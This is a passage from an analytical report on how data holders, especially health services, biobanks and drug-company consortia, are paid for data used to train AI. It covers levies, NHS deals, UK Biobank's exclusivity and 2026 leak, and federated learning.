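In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded brief for the Brussels think tank the Lisbon Council, Biga (2026) argues against mandatory fees while the technology is young. He thinks they could stifle innovation and leave creators with less money in the end, because there would be fewer profitable products to share in. He also warns that changing the EU's rules would cause a "regulatory shock" and that strict limits on data would drive companies abroad.

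Biga estimates that unrestricted data mining could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's economic output by 2035, or €942 billion if owners can opt out. These figures compare rules on access to data, not fees. A levy that replaced opt-outs would give developers more access, so his estimate could support Open Future's plan as well as the current law, unless the fee itself did great economic harm.

A developer couldn't avoid a levy on EU sales by moving abroad. It would have to leave the EU market, giving up 98.5% of its revenue there to save 1.5%. Some developers might still delay new products, particularly if countries charged separate levies with different rules.

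Developers could pass the cost of a levy on to users. If competition forced all of them to charge just enough to cover it, a $20 subscription would rise to $20.30 with a 1.5% levy and to $28.57 with a 30% one. Users keep much of the benefit from AI, so it may be fair for them to pay a little more, but people who barely gain from the service would also pay the higher price.

### The four effects of a levy

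For the *use of existing data*, a levy works like a blanket licence that covers everything public. At 1.5%, it would hardly discourage improvements. The improvement in the earlier hospital example, which cost £2 million, would need to add £2.03 million in revenue to be worthwhile, compared with £2.86 million under a 30% royalty. Germany's trigger would distort developers' choices more, because they could reduce their bills by limiting the kinds of work their models produce.

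A levy's effect on the supply of new data depends mostly on who receives the money. Mensch's fund would pay for new work directly. A fund that paid for each registered work would reward quantity, and people could register thousands of AI-generated pictures unless someone checked them. Photographers who object to training might also stop posting pictures in public, as some in the Unsplash dataset seem to have done, because a levy would leave them no other way to refuse.

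*Entry* is easier when a start-up doesn't have to negotiate licences and pays only once it has revenue. The Cali Fund also exempts companies unless they exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. An exemption like this would protect small developers with low margins, which a revenue levy could otherwise push into loss.

On *money to contributors*, a levy has the same weakness as an extended licence, because collecting bodies can pay only the people they can find. Few forum users belong to such a body, and €45 may not be enough to persuade them to register. Open Future's fixed share for open knowledge projects would at least support the sites where such volunteers contribute.

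## Health services and biobanks that sell access

A levy suits work that anyone can already see, but a hospital can keep medical records closed until a developer accepts its terms. Health services have made such deals for more than ten years, and so have *biobanks*, which store samples and health data for research.

### Why health is the hardest case

Someone who needs a scan for chest pain can't avoid creating a record, whereas a photographer can choose not to upload a picture. Few patients think about AI training when they agree to treatment. Biobank volunteers agree to research, but often years before anyone knows what the research will be.

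The quality of the data also depends on trust, because patients who worry about where their records will end up may tell their doctors less. This harms their care too. Where taxpayers fund the health system, people who contributed no data also have some claim to the value of the models.

Royalties are less useful to a public health service than they seem, because the service also buys the tools that its data helps to create. Suppose a company sells a diagnostic tool only to the NHS, the UK's public health service, and needs £10 a scan to cover its costs and a normal profit. If the NHS takes a 10% royalty, the company has to charge £11.11, and the NHS gets £1.11 of its own money back. A royalty brings in new money only from sales to other customers, or from a company that was already charging far more than it needed to. For sales to the NHS, a lower price would have the same effect with less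 accounting.

Patients can also benefit directly, through earlier diagnosis or better treatment, if their own hospital buys the tool.

### An app in return for records

In 2015 the Royal Free gave DeepMind access to the records of about 1.6 million patients for Streams, an app that warned doctors of possible kidney injury. In return the hospital got free use of the app, but it didn't negotiate a fee or a share of revenue.

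A revenue share would probably have earned very little. The Streams app applied a standard NHS formula, not a trained model. When DeepMind later trained a model to predict kidney injury, it used records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In a 2019 evaluation of Streams, staff recognised kidney injury faster, but patients' recovery did not clearly improve. Google announced in 2021 that it would retire the app.

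The lack of consent caused the lasting damage. The Information Commissioner found in 2017 that the Royal Free had not properly informed patients. A former patient, Andrew Prismall, then sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records the hospital had shared. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2024. To sue as one group, the patients had to rely on harm they had all suffered, and the judges thought that harm was too slight to win more than trivial damages. This left the 1.6 million patients with no practical way to get compensation, even if their grievance was real.

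### Shares in return for records

Sensyne Health, a British company founded by the former science minister Paul Drayson, offered hospitals much more. It used AI to analyse patient records for drug companies. NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals in England, gave it de-identified records, and in return they received shares, annual payments for IT and royalties, according to Digital Health. Reported terms put the royalty at 4% of revenue. (NHS trusts are not data trusts in the sense used earlier.)

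The George Eliot trust in the Midlands received shares worth £2.5 million for records of 746,000 hospital admissions, covering about 300,000 patients, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Sensyne Health and George Eliot Hospital NHS Trust sign strategic research agreement*. That was about £8 a patient. A 4% royalty would have matched the £2.5 million only if Sensyne made £62.5 million from research on the trust's records.

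Investors valued Sensyne at £225 million when it went public in 2018, but by early 2022 it was running out of cash and its shares had fallen to 17p (City A.M.'s *Peer-backed technology firm Sensyne Health plots FTSE departure as financial issues escalate*). In April it agreed a £15 million rescue with lenders, who could convert their loan into new shares. Converting it would leave existing shareholders with almost nothing, and the share price fell by up to 89% in a day (Bloomberg's *U.K. Labour Peer’s Data Firm Drops 89% on Shareholder Wipeout* (2022)).

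Thirteen trusts together held 16.2% of the company, according to Tech Monitor. The campaign group medConfidential (2022) told them that their shares were worth less than 1% of the value assigned when the partnerships began. HSJ's *Trusts left with valueless company shares given in exchange for patient data* called the shares "currently worthless". Two of the largest holders lost nearly $18 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *2 UK hospitals lost nearly $18M when AI startup collapsed*.

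| Trust | What it received | What became of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | £2.5m in shares, and royalties | Under £25,000, or about 8p a patient |
| Cambridge | 4.29m shares, up to £350,000 a year for IT over five years, and a royalty | About £730,000 at 17p, before the April fall |
| Chelsea and Westminster | About $6m in shares | A loss of about $6.5m |
| Oxford | About $6m in shares | A loss of about $11.1m, including the university's |

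Both dollar losses are larger than the original stakes, probably because they were measured from a later, higher share price. They are also paper losses, since the trusts received their shares in exchange for access to records that they still have and can license again.

No published figure shows how much the trusts earned in royalties. Even if Sensyne had made £10 million from research on NHS records, 4% of that would have given the thirteen trusts about £31,000 each.

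The IT payments turned out to be the most reliable part of the deal. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Our agreement with Arcturis* shows that the trust signed in December 2021, months before the collapse, and promised not to sell its shares for two years. The IT payments could reach £1.75 million over five years, more than twice what the shares were worth at 17p. But they were for preparing the data, so much of the money covered a cost the deal had created.

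medConfidential advised the trusts to end their agreements and have the records deleted or returned. Cambridge carried on with the company under its new name, Arcturis. It also leaves out the records of patients who have used the national opt-out, although the opt-out doesn't legally apply to de-identified data.

### What the NHS asks for now

In July 2023, a little over a year after Sensyne's rescue, NHS England's *Value Sharing Framework for NHS data partnerships* (2023) set out four principles:

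1. The cost of access should not prevent good uses of data.
2. The NHS will always charge for access, so that it recovers its costs.
3. The price should depend on how a partner uses the data and not on what kind of organisation the partner is.
4. The NHS should share in the value that its data creates, in proportion to what it contributed.

Under the third principle, a university that develops a commercial product should pay a commercial price, but a company doing non-commercial research should not. The principles are compulsory in some parts of the NHS, such as its new secure data environments, where researchers analyse records on NHS computers without taking copies away. Elsewhere, NHS England strongly recommends them.

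NHS England's *Practical applications of the Value Sharing Framework* (2023) lists several ways to share value: upfront payments, subscriptions, *milestone payments* (due when a project reaches an agreed stage) and royalties on revenue. The list, which isn't meant to be complete, does not include shares in the company. NHS England expects royalties in only a minority of cases, mainly where the partner prefers them, because they could discourage many kinds of research.

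The first and fourth principles conflict, and NHS England mostly favours use, since prices in the secure data environments are mainly meant to cover costs. It reasons that developers can go to other countries for data, so the NHS can ask for more only once its service is as good as theirs. This fits the earlier finding that a seller's price depends on how easily the buyer can replace the data.

Academic research often starts with no product in mind. For those projects, NHS England suggests a "consent to commercialise" clause, which postpones the negotiation until someone wants to sell something. This keeps early research costs down. It also strengthens the hospital's position after training, when data contributors usually lose bargaining power, because the researchers can't sell the result without the hospital's agreement. But an investor who doesn't know whether the hospital will ask for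 a 2% or a 20% royalty may not back the product. Capping the royalty in the same clause would address this.

The rule against exclusive deals dates from 2019, when the Department of Health and Social Care published five principles for data partnerships. The rule makes sense for records that hospitals create anyway, because an exclusive licence would keep out other developers without producing any more records.

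### Nine months' head start

UK Biobank, a charity set up in 2003, allows temporary exclusive access as a way to fund producing new data. Between 2006 and 2010 it recruited 500,000 volunteers aged 40 to 69, who gave blood, urine and saliva and agreed to let researchers follow their health records.

Blood samples, unlike data, get used up, so UK Biobank applies stricter rules to them and requires laboratories to return whatever they measure. Any number of researchers can then use the resulting data.

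In January 2025 UK Biobank announced a project to measure up to 5,400 proteins in each of 600,000 samples. Fourteen companies are paying for the first 300,000. Most are large drug companies, and one is Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs and has the same parent company as Google DeepMind. The companies have the results to themselves for nine months before other approved researchers can use them. UK Biobank's *Report and Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025 gives nine months as the standard period for any project that asks for exclusivity.

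Without early access to the results, each company would prefer to let the others pay for the measurements. Suppose the measurements cost £42 million, or £3 million for each member, and the results are worth £10 million to a company that gets them at the same time as everyone else. A company that pays gains £7 million, while one that stays out gains £10 million if the others pay. If getting the results nine months early raises their value to £15 million, a company that pays gains £12 million, so it does better by joining.

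Everyone else waits, including universities, small companies and the volunteers themselves. How much that costs them depends on when someone else would have paid for the measurements. If outsiders would gain £2 million a month from the results, a nine-month wait costs them £18 million. But if, without the companies, a public funder would have paid for the same measurements three years later, that wait would have cost outsiders £72 million. They lose from the arrangement only if someone else would have paid within nine months.

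Public money seems to have been available. The government matched the companies' funding, according to the annual report, though it might not have done so without the companies. In October 2026 a British government-backed programme awarded the company IMU Biosciences £1.57 million to profile immune cells in 80,000 UK Biobank samples and return the data, according to EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026). That is about £20 a sample, if the award covers the whole cost.

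The advantage from a nine-month head start can also last much longer than nine months. A company that spots a promising protein first can apply for a patent on a drug or test that uses it, and the patent may last twenty years. The volunteers have no claim on those patents. Researchers have filed more than 750 patents that draw on UK Biobank's data, and the biobank's accounts don't list royalties as a source of income.

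UK Biobank earned £12.5 million from access fees in the year to September 2025, about 18% of its income. Data fees made up £7.9 million of that, or roughly £2,100 for each of the 3,800 projects in progress. Sharing all the access fees equally among the volunteers would give them £25 each, and the charity would have to replace the money from other sources.

### A leak and a closed platform

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. One listing described records on all 500,000 volunteers. The records had no names, addresses or NHS numbers, and UK Biobank (2026) believes that nobody bought them. UK Biobank traced the three main listings to projects at Chinese hospitals, according to its oversight committee's June report. In two cases, the hospital blamed someone who had used a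 registered colleague's login.

Since 2024, UK Biobank had required nearly all researchers to work on its own online platform, which should prevent copying better than a contract does. But researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained volunteers' records. The committee made nine recommendations, including a check on every file that leaves the platform, deletion of data researchers had already downloaded, and a way to contact every volunteer on the same day.

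UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request. About 3,000 researchers had been using it each month, for more than 8 million hours of computing. UK Biobank first told researchers that it expected the platform to reopen in early May. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026), the charity's chief executive, then set out a plan for a staged return from September, with no downloads at first and a six-month extension for every project. In mid-November the platform had passed an independent security check but was still waiting for official approval, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By December the University of Manchester's notice *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) described the dataset as reopening.

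At the old rate, researchers would have used more than 50 million hours of computing between the closure and mid-November. Not all of that work was lost, because some researchers can catch up and others were still using data they had downloaded before 2024. The closure also delayed new data. The next release should come in the first half of 2027, according to UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

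Few volunteers withdrew. By 22 May, 276 of the roughly 425,000 whom UK Biobank could contact had asked to withdraw, and 158 had confirmed it. The confirmed withdrawals were roughly eight times the usual monthly number, but only 0.04% of those volunteers. In the 2021 dispute over family doctors' records, more than a million patients in England, around 1.6%, opted out within a month. Unlike the volunteers, those patients had not chosen to take part in research.

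Withdrawals probably understate the damage. Leaving takes effort, and a volunteer who stays may still refuse the next scan or questionnaire. A future study would also have to recruit people who remember the leak. The committee found that the timing of the news caused the most dissatisfaction, since many volunteers learned of the leak from the media. UK Biobank sent its last letters two weeks after the minister's announcement.

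Nobody involved in the leak was arguing about money. Paying each volunteer £25 a year would not have stopped it, but spending that money on checking downloads might have. The leak mainly harmed researchers who had followed the rules and anyone who would have benefited from their work.

### A duty to share at a regulated fee

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, will require hospitals and many other data holders to make health data available for research and other approved purposes, including training AI. This duty applies from March 2029 for most kinds of data and from 2031 for some others, such as genetic data. The regulation won't apply to the NHS, because the UK has left the EU.

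A developer will apply to a public *health data access body*. If the body approves the project, the data holder must supply the data. The developer will analyse it in a secure environment and can take out only anonymous results. The regulation forbids uses such as setting insurance premiums or targeting advertisements. Patients can opt out, although countries may override the opt-out for some public-interest purposes. Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing.

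Fees have to be in proportion to the cost of providing the data, so they can cover the data holder's work in preparing it but not include a share of the profit. If a hospital spends €40,000 preparing scans for a tool that earns €5 million, it can recover only the €40,000. Hospitals can still sign voluntary deals, but few developers will offer a royalty for data they can demand at cost.

For records that already exist, this is close to the ideal price in the earlier hospital example, but it does not fund the collection of new data. If a drug company pays to measure proteins in a European biobank, its rivals could request the data. The regulation protects trade secrets and intellectual property, so the value of a head start like UK Biobank's will depend on how access bodies apply those protections.

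### What patients accept

NHS England commissioned an online survey of 2,000 people and three workshops in late 2022 to test its principles. About 70% of survey respondents thought it appropriate for the NHS to take a share of revenue from products that used its data. A similar proportion supported charging for the cost of access, while 7% thought such charges inappropriate.

Most workshop participants backed a revenue share but struggled to explain why it was fair, beyond a feeling that a small part of a company's revenue could do a lot for the NHS. They also didn't want individuals and small organisations that weren't selling anything to face high charges. These arguments are based on need and ability to pay, not on what a particular patient contributed.

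Earlier surveys found conditional support for companies' involvement. In a 2016 survey by Ipsos MORI for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, 61% of people in Britain said they would rather let companies use health data than lose the benefits of the companies' research. But 17% didn't want companies to have the data under any circumstances. A share of revenue wouldn't change that group's minds, and respecting their view requires an effective right to refuse.

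Survey answers can also differ from what people do when a real company is involved. The NHS survey asked about general principles, while the patients who opted out in 2021 were reacting to a particular plan with a deadline. Surveys are better evidence of which terms people find fair than of how many will let their records be used.

### What access terms change

The arrangements differ in what the data holder gets and in what happens to people who object.

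| Arrangement | What the data holder gets | Who can use the data | Can a person refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Free and DeepMind | Free use of an app | DeepMind | In practice few could, since the hospital had not properly told them |
| Sensyne and NHS trusts | Shares, IT payments and a royalty | Sensyne, on request | In Cambridge, through the national opt-out |
| NHS England's framework | Costs, and sometimes a share of value | Any approved partner | Through the opt-out, where it applies |
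| UK Biobank | Fees, and new data that companies pay for | Any approved researcher, some after nine months | Yes, at any time |
| European Health Data Space | Costs only | Anyone with a permit | Yes, with some exceptions |

Charging no more than cost for existing data does the most to widen its use. UK Biobank's fees are low enough for more than 22,000 researchers in over 60 countries to take part, and those researchers have published more than 18,000 papers. Long negotiations can limit use as much as high prices. NHS England says that differences in the terms trusts asked for had delayed or deterred useful projects. This is a good argument for a standard tariff, even if some hospitals would have negotiated better deals on their own.

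The *supply of new data* depends on someone paying for measurement and on people letting researchers use the results. UK Biobank's head start for funders encourages them to pay, but its leak threatened people's willingness to share their data. Secure platforms help with both funding and willingness to share if they check what users take out as well as who gets access.

*Entry* is easiest where a start-up can pay a modest fee for the same data as a large company. Paying in shares also lets a company with little cash take part, as Sensyne did, but it makes the hospital an investor in a risky business. Protein measurement on this scale favours large companies, because only they can pay for it and they get the results first. A small fund backed by drug companies covers UK Biobank's fees for researchers in lower-income countries, and had supported 60 projects by August 2025.

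On *money to contributors*, none of these arrangements pays patients or volunteers directly. Any surplus goes to the hospital or the charity, which spends it on care or more research. Most of the people NHS England surveyed seem content with that. But patients have to rely on the data holder to negotiate well, and the George Eliot figure fell from £8 to 8p per patient without any of them having a say.

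## Health consortia whose members pool their own data

When a hospital sells access to its records, the developer usually keeps the model and most of what it earns. Some hospitals and drug companies have tried to keep more of the value by forming consortia, whose members either own the company that sells the data or receive the model that their data helped to train.

### Hospitals that own the data company

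Truveta, an American company, sells access to de-identified patient records. A group of *health systems*, which run hospitals and clinics, founded it in 2020. By January 2025 it had 30 member systems and the records of more than 120 million patients, according to Truveta (2025).

Truveta's members have put in money as well as records. In January 2025, 17 health systems and two companies, Regeneron and Illumina, paid $320 million for preferred shares, which usually pay out before ordinary shares if the company is sold or closes. Regeneron, a drug company, paid $119.5 million, and Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, paid $20 million. The health systems paid the other $180.5 million, an average of nearly $11 million each. At a valuation of just over $1 billion, that bought the health systems less than a fifth of the company, in addition to any shares they already had. Truveta didn't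 announce who owned the rest.

That valuation is about $8 for each patient on record, close to the £8 a patient that the George Eliot trust received in Sensyne shares. Up to a third of the valuation could be the cash that the investors had just paid in. As with Sensyne, a member receives no money until it can sell its shares or the company pays a dividend. Truveta's investors can also lose cash as well as the value of their records.

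The money was for a genome project in which consenting patients let researchers use blood and other samples left over from routine tests. For up to ten million people, Regeneron will sequence the *exome*, the small part of the genome that carries the instructions for making proteins. Truveta will add the results to its records for drug companies and universities to study. In return, Regeneron gets the sole right to do research sequencing on the samples and access to the participants' de-identified records, according to Regeneron (2025).

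Regeneron has the exclusive right to produce the data, but Truveta's other customers can use it too. They don't have to wait a fixed period for the results, whereas Regeneron and the other funders of UK Biobank's protein project get a head start. But leftover blood runs out, so a rival with a better sequencing method can't simply repeat the work. In April 2026 Regeneron also agreed a deal with TriNetX, another network, to use the de-identified records of 300 million patients (Regeneron (2026)). Competition from more such networks would lower the price each can charge.

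Neither company announced any payment to the volunteers. Truveta's chief executive, Terry Myerson, compared taking part to signing up as an organ donor. The comparison is weak because American law bans the sale of organs, while Truveta sells access to the data and its members own shares in the company. Volunteers may benefit if the research leads to treatments or if their hospitals spend the gains on care. Several of the leading members, including Northwell and Providence, are non-profits, but nothing ties the income from the shares to the patients whose samples produced it.

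### Hospitals that share a model

Epic, the largest American supplier of software for patient records, runs a consortium of hospitals that use its software. These hospitals can contribute de-identified records to a database called Cosmos, and their approved staff can then search the whole collection. Epic doesn't sell access to it. Cosmos covers 304 million patients and 2,070 hospitals, according to Epic's *About Cosmos*.

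Epic has used Cosmos to train Curiosity, a model that predicts what may happen next to a patient. It learned from more than 100 billion events, such as diagnoses, test results and admissions, in the order they happened. Given a patient's history, it generates several possible futures. If 30 of 100 futures include a return to hospital within a month, the estimated risk is 30%. The model, which Epic first called Comet, matched or outperformed most models built for a single task in Epic's 78 evaluations, according to *Epic unveils AI model for clinical foresight* in Becker's Hospital Review.

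Twenty healthcare organisations are checking Curiosity on their own patients, and Epic plans to build it into its records software in March 2027 (Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*). Any organisation that contributes to Cosmos will be able to use Curiosity.

A patient is more likely to notice a prediction that a doctor could use at the next appointment than a rise in Truveta's share price. But the hospitals use the model without owning it. Epic earns its money from the software, and a hospital that switched to a competitor would risk losing both Cosmos and Curiosity, so Epic could later raise its prices without losing many customers. Patients at hospitals with different software get nothing from the model.

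### Training together without exchanging data

Competing drug companies have more to hide than hospitals do. Each has spent decades testing molecules, and the results show which diseases it is working on. *Federated learning* lets several organisations train one model while each keeps its own data. The one-weight tool from the first section shows how it works with two companies:

1. Both companies start with the same weight, 0.5.
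2. Each trains its copy on its own example. Company A's example (x = 2, y = 2) raises the weight to 0.7. Company B's (x = 1, y = 1) raises it to 0.55.
3. Each sends a coordinator only the change in the weight, which is 0.2 for A and 0.05 for B.
4. The coordinator averages the changes and sends back a new weight of 0.625. Both companies then repeat the process.

A change in the weights can still reveal something about the data behind it, so the companies disguise their changes before sending them. A might add 7 to its change of 0.2 while B subtracts 7 from its change of 0.05. The coordinator receives 7.2 and −6.95, which add up to the correct total of 0.25, but learns neither company's change. With only two companies, each could subtract its own change from the total to find the other's, but with ten, it would find only the sum of the other nine.

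A developer that buys hospital records can pass on copies. Federated learning also prevents this, because the developer never receives the records. But a company that leaves the consortium still can't take back what the model learned from its data.

MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022 with support from a European public-private research programme, was the first large test of such a consortium among competitors. Ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained models on more than 2.6 billion measurements of how over 21 million compounds behaved in 40,000 kinds of test. A cryptographic method combined their model updates after each round of training (*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*). The companies shared the part of the model that turns a molecule's structure into useful features, but each kept private the final part that predicted the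 results of its own tests, so none received its rivals' predictions (*Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022)).

Checking the results was also awkward, because a fair test uses molecules the model hasn't seen, and a molecule in one company's test set might be in another's training data. The companies couldn't compare lists, because knowing which of their molecules resembled a rival's would give away secrets, according to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*. They had to agree on a rule that each could apply separately and that would always put the same structure in the same group.

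*MELLODDY* (2022) reports that all ten companies ended up with better models than they could train alone. The gains were modest, and *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives them as a share of the distance between each company's own model and a perfect one. Models that sort molecules into active and inactive closed 4% of that distance, which would raise a typical score of 0.7 out of 1 to about 0.71. Models that predict the strength of an effect closed 2%, which would raise a score of 0.35 to about 0.36. The share of molecules for which the models could give a confident answer rose by a median of 12%, which may matter more to chemists exploring unfamiliar compounds.

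These companies already had very large archives, so the small gains fit the idea that the benefit of more data levels off. The project was also hard to start. *Paper comment* (2023), by a former student of the project's leader who took part in the early discussions, describes a "painful process".

### Protein structures in company vaults

A newer consortium trains models on a scarcer kind of data, the structures of proteins with drugs bound to them. Drug designers want to know how a molecule will fit into a protein, and models such as AlphaFold 3 learn this from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 protein structures. Only about 10,600 of these contain an approved or experimental drug, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* by the Berlin company Apheris. Drug companies have thousands more that they don't publish. Apheris supplies the technology that lets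 nine of them train on these structures jointly.

In the first project, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda improved OpenFold3, an open-source model built by academics, with 20,167 private structures. Apheris tested the result on 1,056 others. The share of predictions that placed the drug molecule correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and the share that accurately described its contact with the protein rose from 35.6% to 52.1% (Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*). The joint model scored 10 to 11 points higher than the best public model Apheris tested.

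The rise of 16 to 18 points is over the public model, while MELLODDY's companies measured their apparently much smaller gains against what each could do alone. A company could have got part of that rise by training on its own structures. Apheris reports that the joint model beat every version trained on a single company's data, and a company deciding whether to join should look at that margin.

The five participating companies own the finished weights, and each gets the same model, whereas the reward schemes described earlier give weaker copies to members that contribute less. The companies had agreed on data standards, and each supplied 16 of the 80 processors. Each round of training began only when all five had finished the previous one, partly so that they would contribute equally, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*.

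### The member with the best data

Members that contribute equal computing don't necessarily contribute equally useful data, and if they all get the same reward, the member with the least useful data gains the most. In the earlier example, a tool trained on hospital A's scans was worth 60, one trained on C's was worth 20, and one trained on both was worth 90. If both hospitals get the joint tool, A gains 30 and C gains 70.

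If A and C were rival companies, A might lose by joining. Suppose each loses 0.5 for every 1 that the other gains, because customers move to the better tool. A would gain 30 and lose 35, so it would refuse. C would gain 70 and lose 15. Together they would be 50 better off, so C could pay A between 5 and 55 and both would benefit. But if each lost a full 1 for every 1 that the other gained, their gains and losses would cancel out, no payment could make both want to join, and patients would miss out on two better tools.

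*Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham, 2026) studies a payment of this kind. In its model, organisations choose how much artificial data to generate for the shared training, and those with larger errors compensate those with smaller ones. In simulations on standard image datasets, stronger competition reduced both the data members generated and their total benefit, while a higher rate of compensation increased both. This measure of contribution is easy to compute, but a member can have small errors because its data is easy to predict, not because it helps the other members.

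A company can also join but hold back its best data. Suppose sharing its newest structures would make the model worth £1 million more to each of the ten members, including itself, but would cost it £2 million by reducing its lead over the others. Sharing would create £10 million of value at a cost of £2 million, but the company would lose £1 million. Federated learning makes this free-riding harder to catch because each company checks its own data and nobody else can see it.

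Consortia work best when members don't compete closely or when the shared part of the model reveals little about any one of them. Hospitals in different cities, for example, rarely take each other's patients. For the companies with the most to lose, MELLODDY reduced the risk of joining by keeping the final parts of each company's model private, and its public funding reduced the expense.

Another way to limit free-riding is to make access depend on contributing. The drug company Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab in exchange for training the models on their data, which stays with those companies (*Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*). A small company gets tools it couldn't build itself, and Lilly improves its models while keeping control of them.

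### Patients who paid for the research

The most profitable return to a patients' organisation came from money it had invested. Parents of children with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs, started the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, in 1955. From around 2000 the charity paid a small company, Aurora Biosciences, to look for drugs that would correct the disease's underlying fault. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora in 2001, and the charity kept paying, about $150 million in all, in return for a royalty on any resulting drugs.

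American regulators approved the first of them, Kalydeco, in 2012. In 2014 the charity sold its royalties to the investment company Royalty Pharma for $3.3 billion, about 22 times what it had invested. At that return, the charity would have broken even if only one in 22 such investments had succeeded, ignoring the years it waited. The sale also ended its dependence on one company's performance, the risk that sank the NHS trusts' Sensyne shares.

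About 30,000 Americans had the disease at the time, so the sale came to about $110,000 for each of them. The charity put the money towards research and care instead of dividing it among patients. Kalydeco cost about $300,000 a year, and until the sale the charity's income rose with what patients and their insurers paid. Any patients' group that holds a royalty on its members' treatment has this conflict of interest.

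The $3.3 billion is weak evidence about payment for data, because the contract rewarded the charity for risking its money. The charity also ran a patient registry and a network of clinics that could recruit trial volunteers. These probably made it a more attractive partner, but nobody put a separate price on them. A group that had records but no $150 million to invest could not expect similar terms.

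PXE International is a closer test. The parents of two children with a rare disease of the skin, eyes and arteries founded it in 1995. It collected patients' blood and tissue and gave researchers access on condition that the group shared in the rights to any discovery. Sharon Terry, one of the founders, became a co-inventor on the patent for the gene that causes the disease. The group mainly wanted to keep a genetic test affordable. Its income from the patent would have been limited in any case, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene. The group's experience supports the earlier point that a few irreplaceable patients can set terms before the research starts. It also suggests that those terms may be more valuable for the control they give patients than for the income.

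### What outsiders get

| Consortium | What members put in | What members get | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truveta | Patient records, and money from some members | Shares | The data, for a fee |
| Cosmos | Patient records | Searches of the whole database, and the Curiosity model | Nothing directly |
| MELLODDY | Training on private test results | Better versions of their own models | Published methods and some software |
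| Protein structure network | Training on private structures | The joint model and ownership of its weights | Nothing directly |
| Cystic Fibrosis Foundation | About $150 million | A royalty, later sold for $3.3 billion | The drugs, at their market price |

These consortia have enabled a *use of existing data* that fees might not have, because few drug companies would sell their structures to a rival at any reasonable price. The benefit goes mostly to the members. Academics built OpenFold3 from public data, but Nature reported in 2025 that the companies had no plans to offer their improved version to anybody else (Human Progress' *Drug Firms Are Building Their Own Version of AlphaFold*). The companies might refuse to take part if they had to publish the model at once, but they would lose much less by releasing it after a year or two, when newer models would already have replaced it.

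Public money can add to the *supply of new data* and make that data open to anyone. The OpenBind consortium, which works at a British research facility, published its first dataset and model in May 2026, with X-ray images of 699 compounds bound to a protein from one virus (University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026)). The dataset is much smaller than the companies' 20,167 structures, but anyone can use it. LIGAND-AI, a public-private partnership with 18 members, plans to publish similar data on thousands of human proteins (EMBL's *Powering drug discovery through AI-ready protein–ligand data*). Pfizer helps to lead it, so at least one large drug company will share new data with everyone when a public programme shares the cost.

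Consortia are hardest to join when they require members to contribute data. A start-up with no archive has nothing to offer the protein network, though it could pay for access to Truveta's records or train on OpenBind's data. A hospital would have to change its software to join Cosmos.

On *money to contributors*, the companies in MELLODDY and the protein network have a stronger claim to the results than hospitals do. The companies paid for the laboratories and the salaries of their own staff, who produced most of the data. Truveta's volunteers supplied the samples, but its members hold the shares.
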